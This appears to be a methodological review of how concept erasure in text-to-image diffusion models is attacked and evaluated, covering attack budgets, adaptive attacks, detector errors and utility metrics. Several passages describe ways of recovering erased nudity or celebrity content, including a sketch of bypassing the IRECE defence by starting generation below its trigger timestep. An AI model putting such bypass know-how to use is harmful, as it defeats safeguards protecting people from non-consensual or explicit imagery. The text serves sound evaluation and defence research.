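The most obvious setting to equalize is the number of search steps. Weng and colleagues used 1,500 steps for every vector, which puts the three methods on equal terms. More steps could hardly change the results for ESD and UCE, where the attack success rate is already near the maximum. Receler's 56% may have levelled off, or it may still have been rising when the search stopped. A plot of success against steps would show which. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final rate is only a lower bound on what a longer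 search would achieve. Two methods' curves can also cross, in which case the number of steps determines which method looks more robust.

Steps are not comparable across attacks, because a step of UnlearnDiffAtk runs the denoiser and so takes far more computation than a step of Ring-A-Bell. Limiting computing time instead can favor slower methods. *TEA* estimates that SLD and SAFREE make image generation about 1.5 times slower, so if a search has to run the full sampler, a fixed time limit allows about a third fewer attempts against them. They would then look more robust merely because they are slower. It is best to report both steps and time.

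For an attack on a hosted service, the number of queries matters more than either. The count should cover every image the attacker requested, including failed attempts, because a service can limit requests or notice an unusual number of them.

Random seeds can change a result even when the search stays the same. Suppose that an attack prompt produces the concept with probability $p$ in a single image, and that the attack counts as successful if any of $n$ images contains it. The success rate is then

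$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.05$ and $n=30$, this is 79%. A model that produces the concept in 5% of images could therefore have an attack success rate of 79% against an attack that gets thirty tries, as IVO does. The increase is smaller if some prompts work more often than others. If 5% of them always work and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many seeds the attacker tries.

In its celebrity test, *TEA* generated five images from each of 50 Ring-A-Bell prompts and counted all 250 separately. ESD's rate was 16%, or 40 images. Those images could have come from as few as eight prompts or as many as 40, so under an any-of-five rule the rate could be anywhere from 16% to 80%. Part of the gap between ESD's 16% under Ring-A-Bell and its 92% under UnlearnDiffAtk could come from the counting rule.

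An attack that searches from one random starting point can get stuck, so attackers often restart it from several points and keep the best result. Researchers should give every model the same number of restarts and report how they chose the best result. If they use the same detector to choose the result and compute the final score, extra restarts give the attack more chances to exploit the detector's mistakes.

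Papers should also report which model the attack's settings were tuned on. A learning rate that works well against ESD may be too small or too large for a model edited in a different way. Using the same rate for every model can therefore make the search less effective against some of them, even if each attack runs for the same number of steps.

### When the search leaves out part of the defence

Researchers working on image classifiers faced a related problem years earlier. Attackers can make tiny changes to a picture that cause a classifier to label it wrongly. Many proposed defences stopped the standard attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Some had only added a random or non-differentiable step that made the gradients useless to the attacker, while the classifier remained about as easy to fool. Researchers in that field now expect an adaptive evaluation, in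 which the attacker knows the defence and searches for changes that work against the complete defended system.

Inference-time erasure methods are especially easy to test badly. White-box attack code usually computes gradients through the denoiser. If researchers leave SLD's extra guidance term or SAFREE's filter out of the search and switch it on only for the final test, they optimise the attack against a different system from the one they test.

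IRECE, an inference-time defence that Weng and colleagues propose, illustrates the problem. At one denoising step, it uses attention maps to find the part of the latent that matches the target's name and replaces that part with fresh random noise. In the latent inversion test with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced ESD's rate from 93% to 35%, Receler's from 94% to 42% and UCE's from 95% to 54%.

The search for the starting noise didn't include IRECE, so these figures describe an attacker who doesn't know IRECE is there. An attacker who did know might avoid it without any optimisation. IRECE acts once, at timestep 781 of a schedule that counts down from 1,000. Many image editors let a customer start from a partly noised picture, and if generation starts below 781, IRECE never acts. The operator could move that step, but the attacker could then optimise the starting noise through the whole process,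 averaging over several random draws and replacing IRECE's hard threshold with a smooth function. The published test doesn't show whether IRECE would withstand this attack.

Some results show that an attack's search is poorly suited to the defence. A white-box attacker can always use a black-box attacker's inputs, so the best white-box success rate can't be lower than the black-box one. When the black-box attack Ring-A-Bell beats the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk, as it did on AC in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, UnlearnDiffAtk's lower rate reflects a limit of the attack, not the strength of the erasure. A success rate that stays low as the budget grows is also suspicious, especially if the attack may change a large part of the input.

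Adaptive evaluation makes it harder to compare methods on strictly equal terms, because each defence needs its own attack and the result depends on how much skill and time went into designing it. Researchers also have little incentive to work hard at breaking their own method. A sensible compromise is to run the same standard attacks on every model, add an adaptive attack for each defence that the standard ones don't fit, and report the two kinds of result separately.

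### Checking that the attack works

An attack can fail on the original model too, as Ring-A-Bell's Buzz Lightyear prompts did. Moon and colleagues ran 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts per concept, and in their results the problem affects whole categories. The last column of the table below gives the highest rate among the seven erased models.

| Category | Original model, ordinary prompts | Original model, Ring-A-Bell | Weakest erased model, Ring-A-Bell |
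|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 43.7% | 4.6% (AC) |
| Artists' styles | 63.8% | 33.9% | 23.1% (AC) |
| Characters | 68.3% | 39.3% | 25.5% (AC) |
| NSFW | 64.7% | 79.6% | 78.0% (UCE) |

Ring-A-Bell strengthened the requests only for NSFW content. For the other three categories, its prompts were worse than ordinary ones at producing the target, even on a model with nothing erased.

Moon and colleagues conclude that all seven methods are robust for celebrities, because every rate is below 5%. The data do show that the methods resist these prompts, thousands of which worked on the original model. But the prompts are weaker requests than a plain sentence containing the celebrity's name, so the low rates are weak evidence that the methods would resist a better attack.

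Raw rates can also understate a weakness. AC's rate for celebrities rose only from 2.2% on ordinary prompts to 4.6% under attack, but the attack also made the original model less likely to draw the celebrity. As a share of the original model's rate, AC's rate tripled from 3.5% to 10.5%.

The search's starting point may explain part of the weakness. Moon and colleagues started with a random prompt and moved it towards the target's name in the text encoder's space. Weng and colleagues started with ordinary templates, and their attack barely lowered the original model's rate. The kind of concept probably matters too, because many different words lead to nudity, while a recognisable face may require a nearly exact match to one name.

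If that is the reason, the Ring-A-Bell results for celebrities in *TEA* have the same problem. *TEA* reports rates of 8% for UCE and 16% for ESD but none for the original model, so readers can't tell how many of the prompts were usable requests.

For a fixed set of prompts, researchers can drop those that fail on the original model and report how many they dropped. For a re-optimised attack, they should run the same search on the original model with the same budget. Including an erased model known to be weak also helps check that the attack works. In the celebrity test in *TEA*, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 92% against ESD, so a broken implementation can't explain its 4% against the paper's own method. The low figure could still come from a search that fits that method's encoder badly.

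### When the attack supplies the concept

An attack can also look too strong if, like latent inversion, it gives the model a picture of the concept to start from. Weng and colleagues ran latent inversion with four prompts and computed the starting noise on either the erased model or the original.

| Prompt | ESD, noise from erased / original | UCE, noise from erased / original | Receler, noise from erased / original |
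|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9% / 57.3% | 94.9% / 95.2% | 94.4% / 79.0% |
| "image" | 70.7% / 40.7% | 74.7% / 58.9% | 77.3% / 44.8% |
| "object" | 55.7% / 53.1% | 47.9% / 36.9% | 56.9% / 54.4% |
| Target's name | 57.5% / 39.5% | 91.2% / 34.7% | 59.7% / 28.0% |

The rates above 90% closely fit the earlier objection that the sampler can return the picture whatever the model has learned, although the benchmark paper calls this its most severe vulnerability. The original model generated the reference pictures from plain prompts, and copying every picture would score 96.1%. For UCE with an empty prompt, the rates also match those of the reference pictures class by class. Both are 98.7% for dogs, the frog rates are 92.7% and 92.0%, and nine of the ten classes agree to within three points.

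The results with other prompts support this explanation. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are identical, so guidance has no effect and the sampler can retrace its path back to the picture. Other prompts push it off that path. Even the word "image", which is unrelated to airplanes or dogs, lowers the rates by 17 to 22 points. UCE had mapped the target's name to something neutral, so the name no longer pushed the sampler off its path, which probably explains UCE's 91.2% with that name.

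Using noise from the original model makes the test harder, as ESD's drop from 93% to 57% shows. It makes little difference for UCE, because UCE's edit hardly changes the model's predictions when the prompt is empty, and copying therefore works as well as before.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) added a test of whether the recovered noise resembles noise the model might ordinarily start from. They propose that a properly erased model should have no likely starting noise that produces a good image of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods and the original model on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a kind of fish). In every case, the regenerated pictures were close to the references, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, which measures pixel-level similarity) of at least 25 decibels.

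To measure how likely the noise $z$ was, Rusanovsky and colleagues computed its negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution that the sampler draws from:

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,\qquad d=4\times64\times64=16{,}384.$$

They then measured the distance between these values and those of true random noise, and divided it by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the noise for the erased concept is no more unusual than the noise for ordinary photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many ratios were close to the original model's and some were below 1, so they concluded that the methods had not removed the concepts from the models.

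The comparison with ordinary photographs is a useful control, but the likelihood doesn't resolve the objection because it depends on $z$ only through its length. True noise has a length of about 128, so a picture's own latent, rescaled to that length, would score as ordinary noise while still containing the picture. Correlations between neighbouring values would be a better test, because true noise has none.

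Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different starting points for the same picture, which they call distant memories. The average cosine distance between the starting points was 0.58 for a Van Gogh and 0.69 for a tench, their two examples. But unrelated noise vectors of this size have a cosine distance very close to 1, so the starting points had a lot in common. The shared part may well be a trace of the picture.

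Their best reply to the objection is an experiment with a scrambled picture. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and ran the result through a model with churches erased. The reconstruction reached only 15 decibels, about ten times the squared error of one at 25. The noise was also unusual, with a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. By the formula above, true noise averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the scrambled picture's noise is roughly seven standard deviations above average and the intact picture's is about two below.

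Inversion therefore can't reproduce every picture equally well. But a scrambled picture is a very weak control, because even a kind of object the model had never seen would have ordinary edges, surfaces and lighting. A model that has learned those from other pictures might reconstruct the object almost perfectly.

### Controls for supplied concepts

Running the same attack on a model that never learned the concept would answer the objection. The attack's success rate on that model estimates how much the attack supplies by itself. Pham and colleagues ran this control for word vectors, using small models of handwritten digits. Weng and colleagues include no such control, and they don't report the original model's rates for word vectors or latents either.

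Retraining Stable Diffusion without churches would be far too expensive. As a cheaper test, researchers could run latent inversion on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of a cartoon character created after the model's release in 2022. Such a character can't be in the training data. If the attack recovered it in 90% of cases, a 93% rate for an erased concept would be almost no evidence that the model retained that concept. The new character should be about as hard to draw as the erased concept and should not closely resemble an older character in the training data.

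It also helps to check whether the output copies a reference picture. If an erased model can still draw churches, it should be able to draw different ones, with new layouts and viewpoints. Weng and colleagues note that their images from inverted latents are comparable in quality to reconstructions of the reference pictures. They present this as a sign of a successful attack, but copying could produce the same result.

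Their results for word vectors are better evidence that the models retained something of the erased concept. Each image starts from fresh random noise, so the attack can't copy the layout of the reference picture. Recovery also depends on the erased model, so the training pictures alone can't have supplied the birds. Vectors trained on the same bird pictures for the same number of steps recovered birds in 93% of images from ESD and UCE but only 18% from Receler.

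The two attacks also differ in how much harm they can do. Someone who inverts a photograph and gets nearly the same photograph back has gained very little. A learned vector is more dangerous because it could put a real person into scenes that nobody photographed.

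## Deciding whether the concept is in the image

Large comparisons produce too many images for people to check by hand, so they rely on a software detector to classify whether each image shows the concept. A published success rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the model. When few images contain the concept, the detector's false positives can make up most of the rate.

### What each detector looks for

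Most papers detect nudity with NudeNet, which finds body parts in an image and gives each a confidence score. Researchers choose which parts count as nudity and how high the score must be. Q16, a classifier based on CLIP, only separates inappropriate images from the rest. Moon and colleagues use it for nudity, violence and disturbing content, so a clothed but bloodstained figure can count as a failure to erase nudity. MHSC is also based on CLIP but has a small classifier for each theme, which must be trained on labelled images.

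For objects, researchers can use an image classifier or an object detector such as GroundingDINO, which takes a phrase like "garbage truck" and draws boxes around whatever matches it. CLIP can also act as a classifier by matching an image to the closest of several text labels, so the result depends on which labels are included. Chen and colleagues used three NSFW themes and the label "an image" for everything safe, so a picture that was both nude and violent could count under only one theme.

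Specialised classifiers exist for some styles and famous faces. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses one for artistic style, and Moon and colleagues use GIPHY's celebrity detector, whose reported accuracy is 98%.

Vision-language models are more flexible because researchers can ask them about a new concept. Chen and colleagues ask a visual question answering (VQA) model whether the image shows, for example, nudity, and flag the image if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. For characters and styles, Moon and colleagues show the model InternVL three images that the original model generated from a prompt. InternVL then reasons step by step about whether the erased model's image from the same prompt contains the concept. If the reference images also share a background or pose with the new image, that could affect the verdict.

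### How NudeNet's settings define nudity

Two papers that use NudeNet can still count very different things. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows the protocol of each benchmark it uses, so its settings vary even within the paper.

| Setting | Threshold | Female breasts, genitals, anus | Buttocks, male chest | Feet, armpits, belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Negative Prompting*, Ring-A-Bell | Any detection, version 2 | Count | Don't count | Don't count |
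| *Rethinking Negative Prompting*, three other attacks | 0.45, version 3.4 | Count | Count | Don't count |
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | 0.6 | Count | Count | Count |

A shirtless man on a beach counts as safe under the first setting and nude under the other two. A woman in a summer dress with bare feet counts as nude only under the third. *Rethinking Negative Prompting* applies the same setting to every method within a table, so those comparisons are fair, but its rates are not comparable with those of a paper that counts bare feet as nudity.

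The formula for combining body parts also affects how methods rank. Chen and colleagues tested whether each method removes breasts, genitals and buttocks more than other exposed parts. In an earlier version of their study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), they measured how far these three parts fell as a share of all detected parts, and SLD-Max came first of 14 methods. In the later version, they subtracted the percentage reduction in other parts from the percentage reduction in these three, and SLD-Max came ninth of 13. SLD-Max removes most exposed parts of every kind, so its two reductions can't differ by much.

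### How well detectors agree with people

Chen and colleagues compared four detectors with human labels for 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose the VQA model. For horror, it matched the labels on 89% of images, compared with 75% for CLIP and 74% for MHSC. It detected 95% of the horror images, while MHSC detected 16%.

Accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a detector when the concept is rare. MHSC's accuracy looks reasonable only because most images contained no horror, and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 71%. NudeNet's accuracy on nudity was 82%, but by majority vote only 16% of the images showed nudity, so never flagging anything would have scored 84%.

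The horror figures also seem to come from an older set of labels. The accuracy, recall and F1 score for all three detectors imply that 29% of the images showed horror, but the published majority vote gives 21.5%. The text of the study's earlier version puts the share at 29.25%.

The VQA model can still be compared with the published labels. Each published reduction is a whole number of images divided by the number of the original model's images that the VQA model flagged. Working backwards from these percentages gives the following totals for the 8,015 images.

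| Theme | Images with the theme, majority of annotators | Images flagged by the VQA model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1,286 | 1,726 |
| Violence | 879 | 700 |
| Horror | 1,724 | 2,960 |

The VQA model flagged at least 1,236 images in which most annotators saw no horror, so its false-positive rate is almost 20% at best. The mismatch is worst for the prompts from 4chan, where annotators saw horror in 73 images and the VQA model flagged 494. According to the earlier version, the VQA model tends to classify unclear faces as disturbing, particularly on this set.

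An erasure method that removed the horror from those 73 images and changed nothing else would appear to reduce horror by at most 15%. AdvUnlearn's reduction on this set was 31% with the short list of target words and 14% with the long one, while SLD-Max's was 94% and 96%. SLD-Max must therefore have changed hundreds of images that most annotators would have called free of horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods do badly on horror because it is abstract and depends on mood, but the detector's false alarms could also explain much of the result.

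Moon and colleagues tested their detector on a set of Disney characters and a set of artworks. InternVL identified 83.2% of the characters and 82.5% of the styles correctly. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, did slightly better on characters (85.1%) but worse on styles (76.1%).

These accuracies don't separate missed concepts from false alarms. In the same benchmark, however, the detector found Buzz Lightyear in only 0.7% of the UCE model's images under Ring-A-Bell. The rate could not have been so low if the detector had falsely detected him in 17% of images. False alarms must have been rare for this character, so the published rates for characters may be too low.

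Validating a detector on the original model's images or on a public dataset doesn't show how it handles the odd pictures that erased models produce. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) includes a more relevant check, in which five annotators looked for nudity in 2,000 images from each of ten methods (100 prompts with 20 random seeds each). The paper's own method did best, as it had with the automatic detector.

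### What detector errors do to a low rate

Let $p$ be the true share of images that contain the concept. The detector's sensitivity $s$ is the share of those images that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of the other images that it flags by mistake. The observed rate is then

$$r = sp + f(1-p).$$

Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures for horror imply a sensitivity of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 13%, which is lower than the published labels suggest. If an erased model produced horror in 2% of images, the detector would flag $0.95\times0.02+0.13\times0.98$, or 14.6%, of them all. Nearly nine-tenths of the flagged images would be false alarms, and the detector would still flag about 13% of images if the erasure were perfect.

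False alarms also make a reduction look smaller than it is. If the original model produced horror in 80% of images, the detector would report 78.6%, and the reduction would appear to be 81% instead of 97.5%. Missed images distort this comparison less. A detector that missed half the images containing the concept in both models but made no false alarms would halve both rates and leave the percentage reduction unchanged.

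If $s$ and $f$ are known, the true rate can be recovered:

$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

But the correction becomes unreliable when the true rate is close to zero. If the observed rate is 14.6%, a false-positive rate of 11% gives an estimated true rate of 4.3%, while a false-positive rate of 15% gives an impossible, slightly negative one. A small error in measuring $f$ can therefore change the estimate by more than the difference between two good erasure methods.

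The error rates may also vary from one erased model to another. The horror question given to the VQA model includes the phrase "distorted face", so a method that damages faces may appear to create horror. This might partly explain why MACE seemed to make horror 25% to 37% more common on the 4chan prompts. Correcting every method's results with the same $s$ and $f$ would not fix this.

### From verdicts to rates

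Papers compute several rates from the detector's results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, where a case might be one prompt or one reference picture. The Concept Reproduction Rate (CRR), which Weng and colleagues use in *M-ErasureBench*, is the share of generated images in which the detector finds the concept. The two rates are equal when each case has one image.

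Erasure Proportion (EP), which Chen and colleagues use, compares the erased model with the original:

$$\mathrm{EP}=\frac{N_{\text{original}}-N}{N_{\text{original}}}.$$

The detector finds the concept in $N_{\text{original}}$ of the original model's images and in $N$ of the erased model's images. EP is negative if the erased model produces the concept more often than the original. Gandikota and colleagues had already reported this kind of percentage change for nine classes of exposed body parts. The earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study calls the same quantity the erasure score.

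Suppose the original model shows the concept in 80 of 100 cases and the erased model shows it in 20, with one image per case. The ASR and CRR are then both 20%, and the EP is 75%. The ASR changes if researchers count the cases differently.

| Cases that count | Assumption | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | None | 20/100 = 20% |
| Cases that succeed on the original model | All 20 successes are among the original model's 80 | 20/80 = 25% |
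| Cases that succeed on the original model | Only 15 of the 20 successes are among them | 15/80 = 19% |
| Cases that fail without an attack | A plain prompt already produced the concept in 8 of the 20 | 12/92 = 13% |
| All cases, with success on any of five seeds | Each image independently has a 20% chance | 67% |

Dropping cases where the original model fails to produce the concept removes poor requests for it. If an evaluation also drops cases where the erased model produces the concept without an attack, its success rate measures only how much the attack adds. This can make a weak erasure look stronger than it is, because only the harder cases remain. Measuring how often an attacker gets the concept requires counting the cases that succeed without an attack. Reporting the success rate for plain prompts alongside the rate under attack lets readers work out either figure.

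False alarms also become more common when a case counts as a success if any of several seeds works. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 30 harmless images 45% of the time. An attack that tries 30 images per case, as IVO does, could appear to succeed on almost half of the cases even if it never produced the concept.

EP can be averaged across concepts in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose that erasure reduces one concept from 80 images to 20 and leaves another at 10. Adding up the images gives an EP of 67%, but averaging the two concepts' EPs gives 37.5%. The first method gives more weight to concepts that the original model generates often, while the second weights all concepts equally. Papers should report which average they use.

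### Images that are ruined or off-topic

A detector that looks only for nudity counts an image of random noise as safe. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides the failure of some erasure methods. They use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to sort each image into one of four classes: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. For nudity, an image with no recognisable person is not relevant.

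The table below shows their results for 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. SDD is a fine-tuning method, and EBSG is the inference-time method that Kil and colleagues propose.

| Model | Fully unsafe | Not relevant | Safe or partly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| UCE | 49.4% | 3.8% | 46.8% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SDD | 7.6% | 3.8% | 88.6% |
| EBSG | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

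RECE has the best result, an EP of 100%, if only fully unsafe images count. But 36 of its 79 images were not relevant, so Kil and colleagues rank methods by the last column, which they call the safety rate. RECE is far behind SDD on that measure.

That name is misleading, because an irrelevant picture is useless but not unsafe. A company that cares mainly about preventing nudity might reasonably choose RECE. The safety rate also favors Kil and colleagues' own method, EBSG. RECE produces the same share of fully unsafe images as EBSG, or a smaller one, on three of their four sets of attack prompts. Reporting each class separately is better than combining them into one score.

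An image can be irrelevant even if the erasure didn't damage the model. On prompts about illegal activity, Qwen3-VL-8B classed 35% of the images from an unmodified FLUX.1 model as not relevant. Kil and colleagues inspected the irrelevant images from a separate test of EBSG and found coherent pictures that had drifted from the requested scene. The table should therefore also include the original model's share of irrelevant images.

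The four-way verdict is sometimes wrong. Kil and colleagues collected labels from 20 people for 400 images, and report that Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 82.6% of 328 images. Agreement ranged from 93% for sexual content to 70% for harassment. If people disagreed with each other about the other 72 images, these figures overstate how well the model handles unclear cases. The same model also had trouble telling how unsafe an image was. In a public test that asked it to choose the safer of two images, it was right 95% of the time when it chose one, but it called more than half of the pairs a tie.

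### Images that fool the detector

Attacks can also produce images that trigger the detector without showing the concept. This is most likely when the attack and the detector rely on the same model. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts in CLIP's text space, and Q16, MHSC and CLIP-based object classifiers all use CLIP to encode images. The attack could therefore find a prompt whose images these detectors flag even though a person would not see the concept in them.

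As with restarts, using the same detector to select an attack's images and to score them makes the problem worse. Kil and colleagues avoid this in a test that adds noise during sampling, based on Lu and colleagues' probe. For each of the 79 prompts, they generated 24 images and selected one by NudeNet score, one by CLIP similarity to nudity, and one by CLIP similarity to the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B then judged the selected images and detected full nudity for one prompt under each selection rule. Because Qwen3-VL-8B wasn't used for selection, its mistakes couldn't affect which images were chosen, although all three rules may miss a nude image.

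### What to report about the detector

A paper should give the detector's version, its threshold, and the exact body parts, labels or questions it uses. Reporting results at a second threshold also helps readers see whether the ranking of the methods depends on the threshold.

People should check a sample of images from every erased model, without knowing which method produced them. The sample has to include images that the detector didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. If a detector flags 2% of 10,000 images, all correctly, and people find no target concept in 200 of the unflagged images, the detector could still be missing the concept in up to about 1.5% of the unflagged images, at 95% confidence. The true rate could then be as high as 3.5%. Checking 1,000 unflagged images and finding nothing would lower this upper limit to about 2.3%.

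A second detector is most useful if it works differently from the first, as a vision-language model does from NudeNet. Q16 and a CLIP classifier are a weaker pair because they may make the same mistakes. If two detectors rank the methods differently, annotators can help most by labeling the images on which the detectors disagree.

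## Measuring what erasure damages

Researchers usually compute a few standard scores on harmless prompts to check what a model can still draw after a concept is erased. The same model can do well on one score and poorly on another. Most of these scores measure damage to concepts very different from the erased one, although the worst damage is often to similar concepts.

### What the utility metrics measure

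Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of these numbers over real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated images,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

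A lower FID is better, but FID is computed without the prompts, so a model that drew a dog for every cat prompt and vice versa could keep a perfect score.

FID also depends on the number of images. With $m$ real and $n$ generated images, the first term has an expected value of

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{m}+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{n},$$

so it comes out too high, and more so for small samples. The second term has a similar bias, and with 2,048 images or fewer the estimated covariance matrix can't have full rank. The same model therefore gets a worse FID when researchers generate fewer images. Moon and colleagues used 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and Chen and colleagues used 10,000, so readers shouldn't compare FIDs between the two papers.

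FID-SD replaces the real photographs with the original model's images for the same captions, so it measures how much erasure changed the model's images, whether they got better or worse. In Moon and colleagues' results, SLD and MACE have nearly the same FID-SD (4.5 and 4.6), but their ordinary FIDs are 16.2 and 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the original model. Both methods changed the images by a similar amount, but SLD's changes took them further from real photographs. The original model scores zero on FID-SD if the seeds are the same. Running it again with new seeds would show how much of a method's score is ordinary variation.

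CLIP score measures how well an image $x$ fits its prompt $p$, using CLIP's image and text encoders:

$$100\cdot\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\,E_{\text{text}}(p)\big).$$

The CLIP score is good at detecting that a picture shows the wrong kind of thing, but poor at fine distinctions. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased single dog breeds and flowers and checked whether the model could still draw the others. After SPM erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, accuracy on the other breeds fell from 100% to 60%, while the CLIP score only went from 34.97 to 34.96. The drop in accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the original model's perfect score suggests that the test includes only images or breeds it got right. If so, even the original model might score below 100% with new seeds.

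LPIPS compares two images through the features $\hat f$ that a pretrained network computes at each layer $l$ and position $(i,j)$, with learned weights $w_l$:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x')\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer. The LPIPS score depends on which image is the reference. In Chen and colleagues' COCO test, LPIPS stayed between 0.46 and 0.50 for ten methods whose FIDs ranged from 18 to 51. One would expect this if the reference was the COCO photograph, because two pictures of the same caption usually have very different layouts anyway.

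Comparing each image with the original model's image from the same seed is more informative, but easy to get wrong. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) had generated two of the three image sets for *I-CARE*, a study of how erasing one concept affects others, when they found that the seeds before and after erasure didn't match. The mismatch added noise to their results, especially for the two metrics that compare images pixel by pixel or by structure.

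ImageReward is a model trained on people's preferences between images for the same prompt. Its score depends on both content and appearance, so a more polished look can offset a missing object. UCE's average score in Moon and colleagues' benchmark is 0.193, slightly above the original model's 0.172, but erasing concepts is unlikely to have made the model better.

TIFA breaks a prompt into questions. A language model writes $N$ questions $q_i$ with expected answers $a_i$, such as "Is there a dog?" or "What colour is the car?", and a VQA model answers them from the image:

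$$\mathrm{TIFA}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{VQA}(x,q_i)=a_i\big].$$

TIFA's individual answers show which part of the prompt the model failed to depict. TIFA misses anything the questions don't cover, including most distortions, and the VQA model also makes mistakes.

### Where the metrics disagree

In one of Moon and colleagues' tables, MACE's average FID is 13.31, almost the same as the original model's 13.20. In another, its ImageReward for NSFW erasure is −1.403, far below the original's 0.172. Most of this contrast comes from averaging. The 13.31 matches an average over 31 models, of which 30 erase a celebrity, style or character and only one erases NSFW content. The NSFW model has an FID of 22.2, so the damage is visible in FID too.

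The metrics disagree more seriously when we compare the NSFW models with each other.

| NSFW erasure | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 0.17 |
| UCE | 14.0 | 0.19 |
| ESD | 15.7 | −0.28 |
| Receler | 15.9 | −0.07 |
| AC | 16.4 | 0.12 |
| SLD | 17.8 | 0.11 |
| MACE | 22.2 | −1.40 |
| SA | 53.4 | −0.78 |

SA is by far the worst on FID, and MACE is by far the worst on ImageReward. MACE's images may still look fairly photographic but no longer show what the captions describe, while SA's look less natural but stay closer to the captions. ESD has a better FID than AC or SLD but a much lower ImageReward, so a paper that reported only one of these metrics could make ESD look better or worse than AC.

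Chen and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement. Their COCO results are for models with nudity, violence and horror erased together. The last column below shows how much each model reduced NSFW images on ordinary prompts.

| Method | FID | CLIP score | ImageReward | NSFW reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 17.77 | 24.70 | −0.30 | 5% |
| ESD-x | 18.64 | 25.11 | −0.17 | 8% |
| SLD-Medium | 24.02 | 25.47 | 0.02 | 58% |
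| SLD-Strong | 27.72 | 24.66 | −0.11 | 80% |
| SLD-Max | 33.43 | 23.75 | −0.31 | 92% |
| MACE | 51.24 | 16.39 | −1.88 | 34% |

ESD-u has the best FID of the thirteen methods in the study, but it barely erased anything. Its ImageReward is about the same as SLD-Max's, although SLD-Max removed 92% of the NSFW images. MACE did badly on all three metrics. However, its nudity-only model had an FID of 21.2 and an ImageReward of −0.69, so most of the damage came from erasing three themes at once.

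### Why COCO captions are a weak test

COCO captions describe ordinary photographs of people, animals, food, vehicles and furniture. They rarely mention Minnie Mouse, Cézanne or a film star who resembles the erased one. A method can therefore damage a model's ability to generate all three and still score well on COCO captions.

Erasure can damage related concepts without worsening FID, as MACE's celebrity models show. Their average FID on COCO is 12.98, slightly better than the original model's 13.20. But in Moon and colleagues' test of concepts close to the erased celebrity, the share of images showing the requested concept fell from 48% to 24%.

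Some methods also train on COCO captions. AdvUnlearn's default set of harmless prompts comes from COCO, so a COCO test partly measures how well it learned to preserve those prompts. When the target is an everyday object, some COCO captions ask for the target itself, so successful erasure counts as damage.

Damage is also hard to measure for methods that adapt to the prompt. SPM, for instance, intervenes less when a prompt is far in meaning from the target concept. Most COCO captions will hardly trigger it, so its score on them mainly measures the model with little erasure applied.

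### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Moon and colleagues call their test of damage to concepts near the erased one "pinpoint-ness". For each erased concept, they take the 100 closest words in WordNet, a large dictionary database, as measured by CLIP. They generate ten images per word from the prompt "a photo of [word]" and measure how many show it. The original model succeeds 59% of the time on average, so the erased models' results only make sense relative to that rate. UCE retains 90% of it, AC 89%, SLD 85%, Receler 53%, MACE 52%, ESD 44% and SA 22%.

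Moon and colleagues use Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, as a case study. The original model drew a banana in eight of ten images. After each method erased Pikachu, the count fell to six for UCE, five for SLD, four for AC and MACE, two for ESD and SA, and one for Receler. Some of MACE's bananas also had the wrong colour, which a test for the object's presence can miss. The count for yellow birds fell from ten to one with Receler but stayed at ten with AC. Ten images per word is a small sample, and Moon and colleagues hand-picked these words as good illustrations, so the averages over 100 words are better evidence.

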